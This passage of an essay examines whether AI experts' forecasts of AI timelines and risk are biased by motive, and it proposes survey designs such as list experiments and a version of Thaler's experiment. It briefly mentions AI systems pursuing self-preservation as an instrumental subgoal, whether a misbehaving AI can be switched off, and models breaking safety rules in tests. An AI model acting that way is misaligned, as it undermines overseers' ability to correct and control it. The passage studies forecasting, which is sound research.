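Even that figure overstates the evidence, because three of the 11 cases concern sea level and aren't independent. Pielke added that the IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, so anyone could pick a few to support a different conclusion. He quoted Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, who said that the mistakes found in that report all seemed to exaggerate the effects of climate change. Pielke concluded that there was no evidence of systematic bias. His count shows that the evidence was thin, but it leaves out the interviews, and 11 cases are too few to rule out a bias.

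A later check weakens one of the five underestimates. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's 1996 assessment projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next thirty years, close to the actual rise of 9. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre. Ice was the most dramatic part of the forecast, but timidity may not explain the low figure, since scientists knew little at the time about how warm seawater could destabilise ice sheets from below.

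"Least drama" would explain why AI experts underestimated AI progress in the 2022 XPT. It wouldn't explain why superforecasters underestimated it by more, since they don't necessarily share scientists' habits of restraint.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor.

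Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, recalled that Rutherford had taken him aside a few years earlier to say that this research might one day matter to the country's defence and that somebody should keep an eye on it. Some people therefore think Rutherford hid what he believed when he gave the speech.

The two statements are compatible, though. If Rutherford saw a 5 per cent chance that atoms would yield a weapon, he could sensibly tell the public not to expect a power station and still advise a defence official to watch the research. He was also right about the methods of his day. Physicists fired particles at atoms and usually missed, so they used far more energy than they released. Scientists did not discover nuclear fission, which made reactors possible, until the end of 1938, a year after Rutherford's death.

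Even if he did conceal a belief, he may have done so to keep the armed forces away from his laboratory or to avoid frightening people, rather than from fear of looking foolish. We would need his public and private answers to the same question, preferably as probabilities, to measure any gap between them, and no such record exists.

### The list experiment

Researchers can't ask today's experts directly whether they shade their forecasts, because those who do may not admit it. A list experiment lets them answer truthfully without revealing anything about themselves. The researchers divide the experts into two groups at random and show the first group four harmless statements:

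- I write code most days.
- I have lived in more than two countries.
- I reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I have taught undergraduates.

The experts report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones. The second group sees the same statements and a fifth: "I have publicly given a later date for human-level AI than the one I believe." The groups should be alike apart from this statement, so it accounts for the difference between their average counts:

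estimated share = average count with the fifth statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.3 and 2.1, about 20 per cent of the experts have publicly given a later date than they believe, though nobody can tell which ones.

The price of this secrecy is a large sample, because the counts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the share at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed is approximately:

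people in each group = 2 × (2.8 × spread of counts ÷ share)²

If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and the true share is 20 per cent, this comes to 2 × (2.8 × 1 ÷ 0.2)², or 392 people in each group. At the 15 per cent response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the researchers would have to invite more than 5,000 people. If they divided LEAP's 339 experts in half, they could reliably detect only a share of about 30 per cent or more.

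With 392 people in each group, the estimate would still have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a result of 20 per cent would be compatible with anything from 6 to 34 per cent. If the same 784 people answered a direct question, the margin would be only 3 points. The list is therefore worth using only if many people would answer the direct question falsely.

Fewer people are needed if the harmless statements rarely apply to the same person, because most counts will then be close to two. If the count for those four statements had a standard deviation of 0.5, each group would need about 130 people, after allowing for the variation that the fifth statement adds. More of the experts would also be protected, because fewer would find that all five statements apply to them and have to choose between lying and answering "five", which gives them away.

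A third group should see a statement about giving an *earlier* date than the one they believe, to test for hype in the same way. With a standard deviation of 1, the three groups would need 1,176 people in total. The researchers could also add a reason to the statement, such as "because I didn't want to look foolish", to help distinguish fear of overclaiming from a wish to avoid regulation.

A list experiment can't detect experts who have convinced themselves of a late date, because they would truthfully say they believe it. It also doesn't measure how much experts delay their forecasts. An expert who says 2036 instead of 2035 adds as much to the count as one who says 2060 instead of 2035.

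### Guessing what colleagues think

Peer forecasting is another way to look for hidden opinions. Each expert anonymously gives a forecast and then guesses their colleagues' typical forecast. If many experts keep early dates to themselves, each of them will hear mostly late dates and guess a later one than their colleagues typically gave.

Caviola and Saad (2025) tried this in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they asked 67 people how likely it was that "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. Participants also predicted their own group's median answer, and part of their pay depended on accuracy.

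| Group | People | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues' answers by 18 points, and chance alone would produce so large an error in only about one in a hundred surveys. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from talking about early dates, which would make belief in them seem rarer than it is. The digital minds researchers also guessed too low, but chance could explain their error. The forecasters guessed too high, though there were only seven of them.

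Caviola and Saad offer other explanations. Participants may have thought that they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that other people were generally too conservative. Or the survey may have attracted people who forecast early dates, and the participants may not have allowed for this.

The AI experts may have judged their field correctly but failed to realise that the people taking this survey were unusual. Another survey makes this explanation quite likely. In the May 2024 survey on subjective experience, AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 per cent by 2034 and 50 per cent by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 34 per cent by 2040, close to the 32 per cent that the AI experts guessed. The match could be a coincidence, because the surveys defined their subjects somewhat differently.

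To rule this out, researchers could tell participants how they had recruited the sample, then ask them to guess the median date that colleagues would give under their own names and the median they would give anonymously. Suppose the actual medians are 2045 for signed answers and 2035 for anonymous ones. If participants guess 2045 and 2036, that would show that colleagues hide early dates and know that others do too. If they guess 2045 for both, they are mistaking one another's public caution for their real views. If the actual medians were instead both 2045, there would be no difference for fear to explain.

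### A reasoned case for slow change

Some researchers give detailed reasons for their caution. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow change because a technology has to pass through several stages. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products. A language model is a method, and a code editor built around it is a product. People then have to learn to use the editor and reorganise their work to benefit from it. He warns that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product that uses it will be useful. For example, a model might diagnose diseases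 from written cases better than doctors, but a hospital would still have to connect it to patients' records, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can't predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while AI had not manipulated elections in the way many had predicted. These examples are a reason for wide uncertainty, but they don't show that change will be slow.

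*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't make AI normal. A technology can spread slowly for some years and then do things that no earlier technology did. There is also some evidence that adoption can be faster than people expect. The forecasters AI Digest surveyed for 2025 were close on several benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

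The argument is mainly about adoption, so it gives little reason to expect HLMI to arrive late. Someone who holds this view can predict a very high score on next year's medical benchmark and still expect hospitals to change slowly. An expert who fears overclaiming would hesitate to make either prediction under their own name if it sounded bold.

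## Separating motive from honest disagreement

Two honest people who start with different beliefs will often read the same evidence differently, so resistance to evidence doesn't by itself show motivated reasoning. A critic who accused Narayanan and Kapoor of ignoring the evidence of rapid progress would need something more to show that their reasoning was motivated.

### Two honest experts and one test result

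Ines and Tomas are two invented AI experts. Ines thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that today's methods will lead to HLMI by 2040, and Tomas thinks the chance is 10 per cent. A company then announces that its model has passed a hard reasoning test.

The two experts, Ines and Tomas, agree that a model would have an 80 per cent chance of passing a fair test if today's methods are on course for HLMI, and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't. They also agree that a model which had seen the questions in training would have an 80 per cent chance of passing either way. But Ines thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the questions leaked into the training data, while Tomas puts the chance at 70 per cent.

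By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply their odds by the chance of a pass if the methods are on course, divided by the chance of a pass if they aren't:

Ines: 4 × 0.80 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 12.3, or 92 per cent

Tomas: 1/9 × 0.80 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14, or 12.5 per cent

Ines's estimate rises by 12 points and Tomas's by only 2.5. Bayes' rule also requires Tomas to raise his estimate of the chance of a leak from 70 to 88 per cent. He reasoned just as carefully as Ines did, although an onlooker would think he had shrugged off an impressive result and then blamed the test.

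Honest people can even change their views in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the company withholds its next model and says it is too dangerous to release. Ines, who thinks the company is candid, concludes that the model is powerful. Tomas thinks companies say such things when progress has stalled, so he concludes that the model is weak.

A better check on Tomas is to give the model new questions that nobody could have leaked. If the model passes, his estimate should rise from 12.5 to about 36 per cent. If his estimate doesn't change and he can't say why, motivated reasoning becomes a more plausible explanation. Even if he applies Bayes' rule correctly, he may have settled on his original 10 per cent years ago because he disliked the alternative, and that bias would carry into every new forecast.

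### What experts disagree about

Tomas and Ines disagreed about a fact, whether the questions had leaked. Real disputes about AI are more often about what will happen and what causes what. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject and looked for premises that clashed.

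The table shows what kind of premise each disagreement rested on. It leaves out disagreements that would disappear if the two speakers settled another one.

| Subject | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Human relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 29.6% | 10.4% |

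Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one.

These results seem to favour honest disagreement, but motivated reasoning could produce similar ones. Kunda describes people as needing a respectable case for the conclusions they want. Such people would find it easier to distort a forecast or a claim about causes than a fact that anyone can look up. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do.

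Values and definitions mattered most in the debate about relationships, where speakers disagreed about whether time with an AI companion can count as real human connection. Attachment to the human mind could plausibly affect that judgement. But there were so few arguments on this subject that the larger role of values could be due to chance. The models also paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, and in about three-quarters of the pairs on this subject, the two conclusions didn't contradict each other.

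Podcast guests from industry were less pessimistic than academics. After adjusting for the topic, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about 55 per cent lower for technical staff in industry than for academics, and about 43 per cent lower for industry leaders. We would expect this if people in industry wanted to avoid regulation, but also if they were promoting their products or if people who worry about AI tend not to work in the industry. The guests were speaking in public and the podcast's host chose them, so they may not be typical of their professions.

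### Experts who don't know the arguments

Some experts may be unworried because they have never studied the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

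The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Low estimates of danger may come from ignorance rather than motive, but the survey can't establish this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who don't want to worry may avoid the subject. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in that view.

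Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of controlling AI, an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. None of the readings had a statistically significant effect on their ratings.

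This is weak evidence of stubbornness, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. By the formula used earlier for LEAP's professions, a comparison of two readings could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. A short article would have to be very persuasive to have so large an effect.

An honest expert also has no reason to change their mind on hearing an argument they have already considered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about existential risk raised their estimates at the Harvard event in March 2026. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The experts may have been defending their opinions, or the speaker may have told them nothing new.

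### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the XPT. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the 22 participants included both general forecasters and specialists. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

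The two sides moved little closer together. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would have taken. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25, and a 0.12 per cent chance means odds of about 0.0012, so:

0.25 ÷ 0.0012 ≈ 208

To raise a sceptic's forecast to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. A pass on a fair test multiplied Tomas's odds by four, so a sceptic would need almost four independent pieces of evidence that strong. Few events before 2030 are likely to provide that much evidence, so an honest sceptic could remain unconvinced for years.

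The participants' failure to learn from one another is harder to explain. If a thoughtful, well-informed person puts the risk at 20 per cent, that opinion is some evidence that people with lower estimates should raise them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the XPT argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. Each side must have thought that the other was misreading the evidence. They may have had good reasons, or they may have noticed bias more readily in their opponents than in themselves, as Ballantyne would expect.

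The specialists were more pessimistic than forecasters outside the field, especially about AI. This counts against the idea that a wish to avoid regulation explains the gap, since that motive would have led them to play down the danger. But they may have specialised in these risks because they were already worried.

### Thaler's experiment

These studies can't separate motive from honest disagreement because nobody knows how much an unbiased person should have changed their beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler solved this problem by giving people messages that shouldn't change an unbiased person's beliefs at all.

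In June 2018 Thaler asked American online workers factual questions on subjects that divide Democrats and Republicans. In one question, he told them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the 2016 rate. The answer was 53, but Thaler expected Republicans to want a higher number and Democrats a lower one.

Each question had four steps:

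1. The participant gives a median estimate, a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random, without revealing which. "True News" always tells the truth and "Fake News" always lies.
3. The source tells the participant that the answer is greater than their estimate, or that it is less.
4. The participant says how likely it is that the message came from True News, from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

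Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above the participant's estimate, and the participant has just said that the chance of this is 50 per cent. Fake News sends it if the answer is below the estimate, and the participant thinks that this has a 50 per cent chance too. So:

odds of True News after "greater" = odds before × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = odds before

The same calculation applies to the message "less", so an unbiased person must trust both messages equally, and as much as they trusted the source before it sent anything.

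Honest differences in starting beliefs don't affect this result. If the question were about AI, Ines might estimate 70 and Tomas 20, but each would be told only whether the answer was above or below their own number. A general tendency to react too much or too little to evidence doesn't affect the result either, because these messages contain no evidence about the source.

Someone who wants the answer to be high will trust "greater" more. In Thaler's model, such a person acts as if they had received an extra piece of evidence in favour of what they want to believe:

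log odds after = log odds before + susceptibility × (appeal of the message if true − appeal if false)

Susceptibility is zero for an unbiased person. Suppose a motivated person starts with 50 per cent trust in a message, then multiplies the odds by 1.2 if the message is welcome or divides them by 1.2 if it is unwelcome. Their trust becomes 54.5 per cent for a welcome message and 45.5 per cent for an unwelcome one. The 9-point gap measures the effect of the motive.

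### What Thaler found

Thaler analysed the answers of 987 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, but left those who liked both parties equally out of most comparisons. Participants trusted messages that favoured their party 9.1 percentage points more than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among people with stronger party preferences.

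The experiment also included three neutral questions, about the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States and a random number between 0 and 100. People trusted messages about these less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones, so they seem to have believed good news too readily and also doubted bad news too much.

On the political questions, participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, but on the neutral questions they didn't trust it more. The design would produce this gap if motives had already affected participants' estimates. Someone who wants a high number will tend to guess too high, so True News tells them the answer is less than their guess, which is unwelcome, while Fake News tells them it is greater. This may be the most useful finding for AI forecasts, because it links a motive to an error in what people believed beforehand.

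Half the participants could also revise their estimates, and they were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party. A year later Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants and confirmed the main results.

The effect was moderate. Differences in how much people trusted messages favouring each party explained 13 per cent of the variation in their political beliefs, compared with 7 per cent for age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their home state combined. Most of the disagreement must have had other sources or come from motives that the experiment didn't measure well.

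### A version for AI experts

Nobody appears to have run Thaler's experiment on AI experts. It would need numerical questions whose answers researchers have collected but not yet published. The table gives one such question for each suspected motive.

| Motive | Question | Welcome message |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the human mind | Editors compared pairs of stories, one by a prize-winning author and one by AI, without knowing which was which. In what percentage of pairs did they prefer the AI's story? | "Less" |
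| Regulation avoidance | In what percentage of test runs did a leading AI model break a safety rule? | "Less" |
| Fear of overclaiming | What percentage of researchers' boldest forecasts for 2026 came true on time? | "Less" |

The last question relies on the assumption that cautious experts would like to hear that bold colleagues were wrong. It can only detect experts who have persuaded themselves of what they say. A list experiment is better suited to detecting experts who hide what they believe.

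The story question can help separate attachment to the human mind from a sincere belief that machines lack creativity, which a label experiment cannot do. An expert who holds that belief will give a low estimate, perhaps 10 per cent, but should still trust "greater than 10" and "less than 10" equally.

All three welcome messages are "less", so a general habit of trusting that word would look like a motive. Thaler didn't have this problem because his Democrats and Republicans usually wanted opposite answers, so the effects of such a habit would largely cancel out. The experimenters should therefore add neutral questions, such as what percentage of papers at a conference had an even number of authors, and subtract any gap they find there. They could also reverse the wording for half the experts, for example by asking how often the editors preferred the human story.

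Suppose 450 experts answer the three questions and four neutral ones. These are invented averages:

| Question | Trust after "less" | Trust after "greater" | Gap | Gap minus neutral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 60% | 50% | 10 | 8 |
| Safety tests | 57% | 52% | 5 | 3 |
| Bold forecasts | 55% | 52% | 3 | 1 |
| Neutral (average of four) | 55% | 53% | 2 | – |

Thaler's standard error implies that individual trust ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. If the ratings here had the same spread, each figure in the last column would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The effect of attachment would then be between 2.4 and 13.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two figures could easily be due to chance, but that wouldn't show that those motives are absent.

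For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of experts needed is approximately:

people = (5.6 × standard deviation ÷ effect)² × (1/*m* + 1/*k*)

Here *m* is the number of questions about the motive and *k* is the number of neutral questions. Detecting an 8-point effect with one question about the motive and four neutral ones requires about 450 people. Detecting a 3-point effect with the same number of questions would require about 3,200, more than answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey. With eight questions of each kind, about 640 people would be enough to detect the 3-point effect. Adding questions is easier than recruiting more experts, though it makes the survey longer for each expert.

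An AI company employee who owns shares may instead want AI's stories to win, and would then trust a result of "greater" more. The experimenters should therefore ask everyone, some weeks before the experiment, how much they value human uniqueness and whether they own shares in AI companies. They should then analyse the groups separately, which would require enough people in each.

The experimenters should publicly register their plan before collecting any answers, as Thaler did for his replication. The plan should state which message each group is expected to welcome, how many people will take part, whose answers the researchers will exclude and how they will calculate the gap. Without it, they could call the result hype if shareholders trusted "greater", or regulation avoidance if shareholders trusted "less". Testing three motives also makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were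 independent and none of the motives had any effect, there would still be a 14 per cent chance that at least one looked significant.

The experimenters should also ask for timelines, as in the proposed test with proofs, because a trust gap isn't measured in years. They should check the original estimates against the editors' actual preferences too. If experts guessed that editors preferred the AI's story in 25 per cent of pairs and the true figure was 40 per cent, the error would be in the direction that attachment predicts.

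### How the test can fail

The calculation depends on the estimate being a true median. Suppose an expert carelessly gives a number but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is higher. If the expert is unbiased and starts from 50 per cent trust, they should put 60 per cent trust in a "greater" message and 40 per cent in a "less" message. That 20-point gap has nothing to do with motive, yet it is more than twice the gap Thaler found.

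The question about safety tests is especially prone to this mistake. An expert might think that the most likely failure rate is 1 per cent, the median is 3 per cent, and the mean is 6 per cent because the rate could be very high. If she gives 1 per cent, she will rightly trust "greater" more, which could hide a wish to avoid regulation. If she gives 6 per cent, she will rightly trust "less" more and look biased.

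Thaler checked for this by also asking participants for a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. About a third of their estimates on the political questions were exactly in the middle of that range, and the results for those estimates were similar. Experimenters could also ask the experts which side of their estimate they would rather bet on, and let them adjust the estimate until they had no preference.

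Thaler's scoring rule gave people another reason to misreport the median. Participants earned points for both the estimate and the trust rating, and more points meant a better chance of a $10 bonus. Someone who thought the answer was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 could expect 170 points by guessing 10, but 190 by guessing 20, because they would then know that "greater" was a lie. Thaler found no sign that people did this. Their estimates were about as accurate in later rounds as in the first, when they couldn't have planned it because they hadn't yet seen a trust question. Paying experts for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, would reduce the incentive but not remove it.

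A hasty estimate is harder to deal with. An expert might type 30, then remember a relevant study while reading the message and decide that 25 would have been better. The expert would then have good reason to put more trust in the message "Less". Thaler concedes that his results could arise without motivated reasoning if people's first guesses were systematically less favourable to their party than their considered opinions. Experimenters could make the experts wait a minute and confirm their estimates before showing them any message.

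AI experts are also more likely than online workers to guess the study's purpose. Many use probability every day, and some will notice that the messages carry no information. Those who do will answer "50 per cent" each time, however biased they are when they read a real paper about AI. To make the purpose harder to guess, the experimenters could spread the questions over several months of an ordinary forecasting survey. At the end, they should ask the experts what they thought the study was about and report the results with and without those who guessed correctly.

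Other experts might use their answers to make a point. Thaler's participants could have been doing the same when they revised their first estimates further in their party's favour. He argued that people who only wanted to support their party would already have done so in their first estimate, and would have had no reason to move further.

The possible sources of the message must have no reputation. If the experimenters named an AI company as one of them, an expert could reasonably expect it to exaggerate its model's success, so trusting a message that said "less" would be good judgement. Thaler avoided this by having a computer choose between a source that always tells the truth and one that always lies.

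Finally, some experts may already know the answers. Only 0.7 per cent of estimates in Thaler's experiment were exactly right, so participants can rarely have looked them up. But AI experts may have heard an unpublished result from a colleague, or could ask an AI model to search for it. An expert who checks the answer after giving an estimate will know whether the source was right and give a rating of 0 or 10. Because the computer chooses the source at random, this mostly adds noise rather than bias, but it would make a real motive harder to detect.

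## How far to correct an expert's forecast

Nobody has run most of the proposed experiments, so anyone who must use an expert's forecast now has to decide from incomplete evidence how far to correct it. Past forecasting scores justify a modest correction at most, and there is no good reason to correct for a suspected motive until someone has measured its effect.

### Shifting the log odds

The simplest correction would be to add a fixed number of percentage points. But ten points matter far more to a forecast of 1 per cent than to one of 50 per cent, and they would turn 95 per cent into 105. Working with log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoids both problems:

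corrected log odds = stated log odds + shift

Suppose an expert gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will do a certain job as well as people by 2030, and similar experts have erred low by an estimated 0.7 on this scale. The stated odds are 0.25, so:

ln(0.25) + 0.7 ≈ −1.39 + 0.70 = −0.69

A chance of about 33 per cent means odds of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is about -0.7. Adding 0.7 to the log odds of a forecast roughly doubles its odds, so it would raise 2 per cent to 4 and 90 per cent to 95.

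If there is only a 50 per cent chance that this expert shares the bias, the reader should mix the two numbers:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 33% ≈ 27%

The same method can correct a timeline. LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they put a 25 per cent chance on 2039 or earlier. A shift of 0.7 in log-odds turns a stated 33 per cent into 50 per cent. If the experts' probability rises in a straight line between the two dates, it reaches 33 per cent around 2043, so the correction would bring their median date forward by about seven years.

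### Where the size of the shift comes from

We can know that an expert owns shares or fears ridicule without knowing whether to move her forecast by one point or by thirty. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides forecasting error into bias, random noise and missing information, and points out that nobody can estimate the bias in a one-off set of forecasts without data on outcomes.

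Companies that forecast their own sales regularly find out how large their errors were. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* found that a considerable part of the error in forecasts that staff had adjusted by hand was systematic, and that correcting for it using past errors made the forecasts substantially more accurate.

Experiments can also measure the size of a bias, but only for the kind of judgement they test. In the study of literary texts, correct labels shifted judgements by about 0.3. That figure might help correct a reader's opinion of a machine's story, but not an expert's date for HLMI. In the invented before-and-after test, correcting the shareholders' 3-point drop would take a shift of 0.3 to 0.4 in their answers to questions about risk.

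The XPT provides some of the best data on how AI experts' past forecasts turned out. If we treat the probability that forecasters gave to each AI outcome as the chance of a result at least that good, an unbiased group's probabilities should be above 50 per cent as often as below. The log odds of the experts' four probabilities average −1.26, so adding 1.26 to each would centre them on 50 per cent.

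Some of that 1.26 is probably luck. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards what they would have believed without the data. If we had no reason beforehand to expect a bias in either direction, we should pull the estimate towards zero:

shrunken shift = observed shift × *B*² ÷ (*B*² + *s*² ÷ *n*)

Here *B* is the size of bias that would have seemed typical beforehand, *s* is the spread of single results due to chance, and *n* is the number of independent results. For an unbiased forecaster, *s* is about 1.8. Assuming *B* is 1 and the four results are independent, the shift is about 0.7, the figure used above.

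### Four benchmarks count as little more than one

As noted earlier, the four results weren't independent. When results are equally correlated, the number of independent results they are worth is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of the same models. At that correlation, four benchmarks give only as much information as 1.25 independent ones. The shrunken shift therefore falls from 0.7 to about 0.35, which raises the expert's 20 per cent to 26 per cent instead of 33.

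More benchmarks would hardly help, since even a thousand would give only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the limits on what dependent sources can add tend to be "remarkably low".

Other analyses also find that benchmarks overlap. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4 per cent of the variation in leading models' scores to a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, two of which, MATH and MMLU, were also in the XPT.

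These studies measure how similarly models score, but the formula requires the correlation between forecasters' errors, which nobody seems to have measured. Epoch AI also warns that including models from many years raises the correlations between scores, because newer models beat much older ones on almost any test. That matters less here because the XPT's forecasters were predicting how scores would rise over time.

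The overlap also weakens the evidence that there was any bias. Four independent figures from an unbiased group would average as low as the experts' 24.6 per cent about 4 per cent of the time, but a single figure would be that low about 25 per cent of the time.

We also can't apply the same shift to estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

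### How correction goes wrong

People often correct forecasts too much. *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an OTexts forecasting textbook, warns that practitioners adjust statistical forecasts much more often than they should, and that adjusting a forecast makes it feel like their own. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, also report that companies adjust forecasts too much. Disliking an expert's conclusion adds to the temptation to change it.

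An expert's past scores measure the whole error, whatever caused it. If all three motives lowered the forecast, their combined effect on the log-odds was 0.7. An official who suspects all three and adds 0.7 for each would correct for the same error three times, turning a forecast of 20 per cent into 67.

A shift estimated from forecasts made in 2022 may also be out of date. Among LEAP experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38 to 53 per cent. If experts have already learned from their mistakes, adding the old shift would correct the same error twice. It's hard to tell how much of the error remains. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers' median date moved closer between 2016 and 2023 because of real progress or because of the old habit of placing AGI about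 twenty years away. Some evidence suggests that experts are still too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters and the public.

Readers should be as willing to correct forecasts they like as those they dislike. If they move a sceptic's dates earlier, they should also be willing to move an optimist's later. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable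 progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. At the revised rate, a change they expected to take 12 months would take 16.

Even people who underestimate AI overall can overestimate it on a particular question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that some forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because AI companies work hard to do well on it. The median forecast was too high, so shifting it upward would have made it less accurate.

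People with nothing at stake seem to need more correction than the experts, so asking them instead would probably not be safer. The calculation that gave an unshrunken shift of 1.26 for the XPT's experts gives about 2.5 for its superforecasters. The general public has expected even slower progress. In spring 2026 the public's median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2037, seven years later than the LEAP experts' median.

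### Averaging a panel

To correct one expert's forecast, a reader needs a record of errors by that expert or by similar ones. Averaging several experts' forecasts requires no record, but it removes only the errors that differ between them. Satopää and colleagues tested this on four years of geopolitical forecasts, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Averaging the forecasts of untrained people improved their score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Increasing the number of forecasters from five to 75 helped only a little and did not remove the bias.

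Taking the mean of several forecasts adds a bias towards 50 per cent. Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that if the right answer is 99 per cent, careless forecasters can be far too low but only slightly too high, so their mean will be too low. The median largely avoids this problem. On one set of questions that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) analyses, using the median instead of the mean improved the public's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.145, but made little difference for superforecasters.

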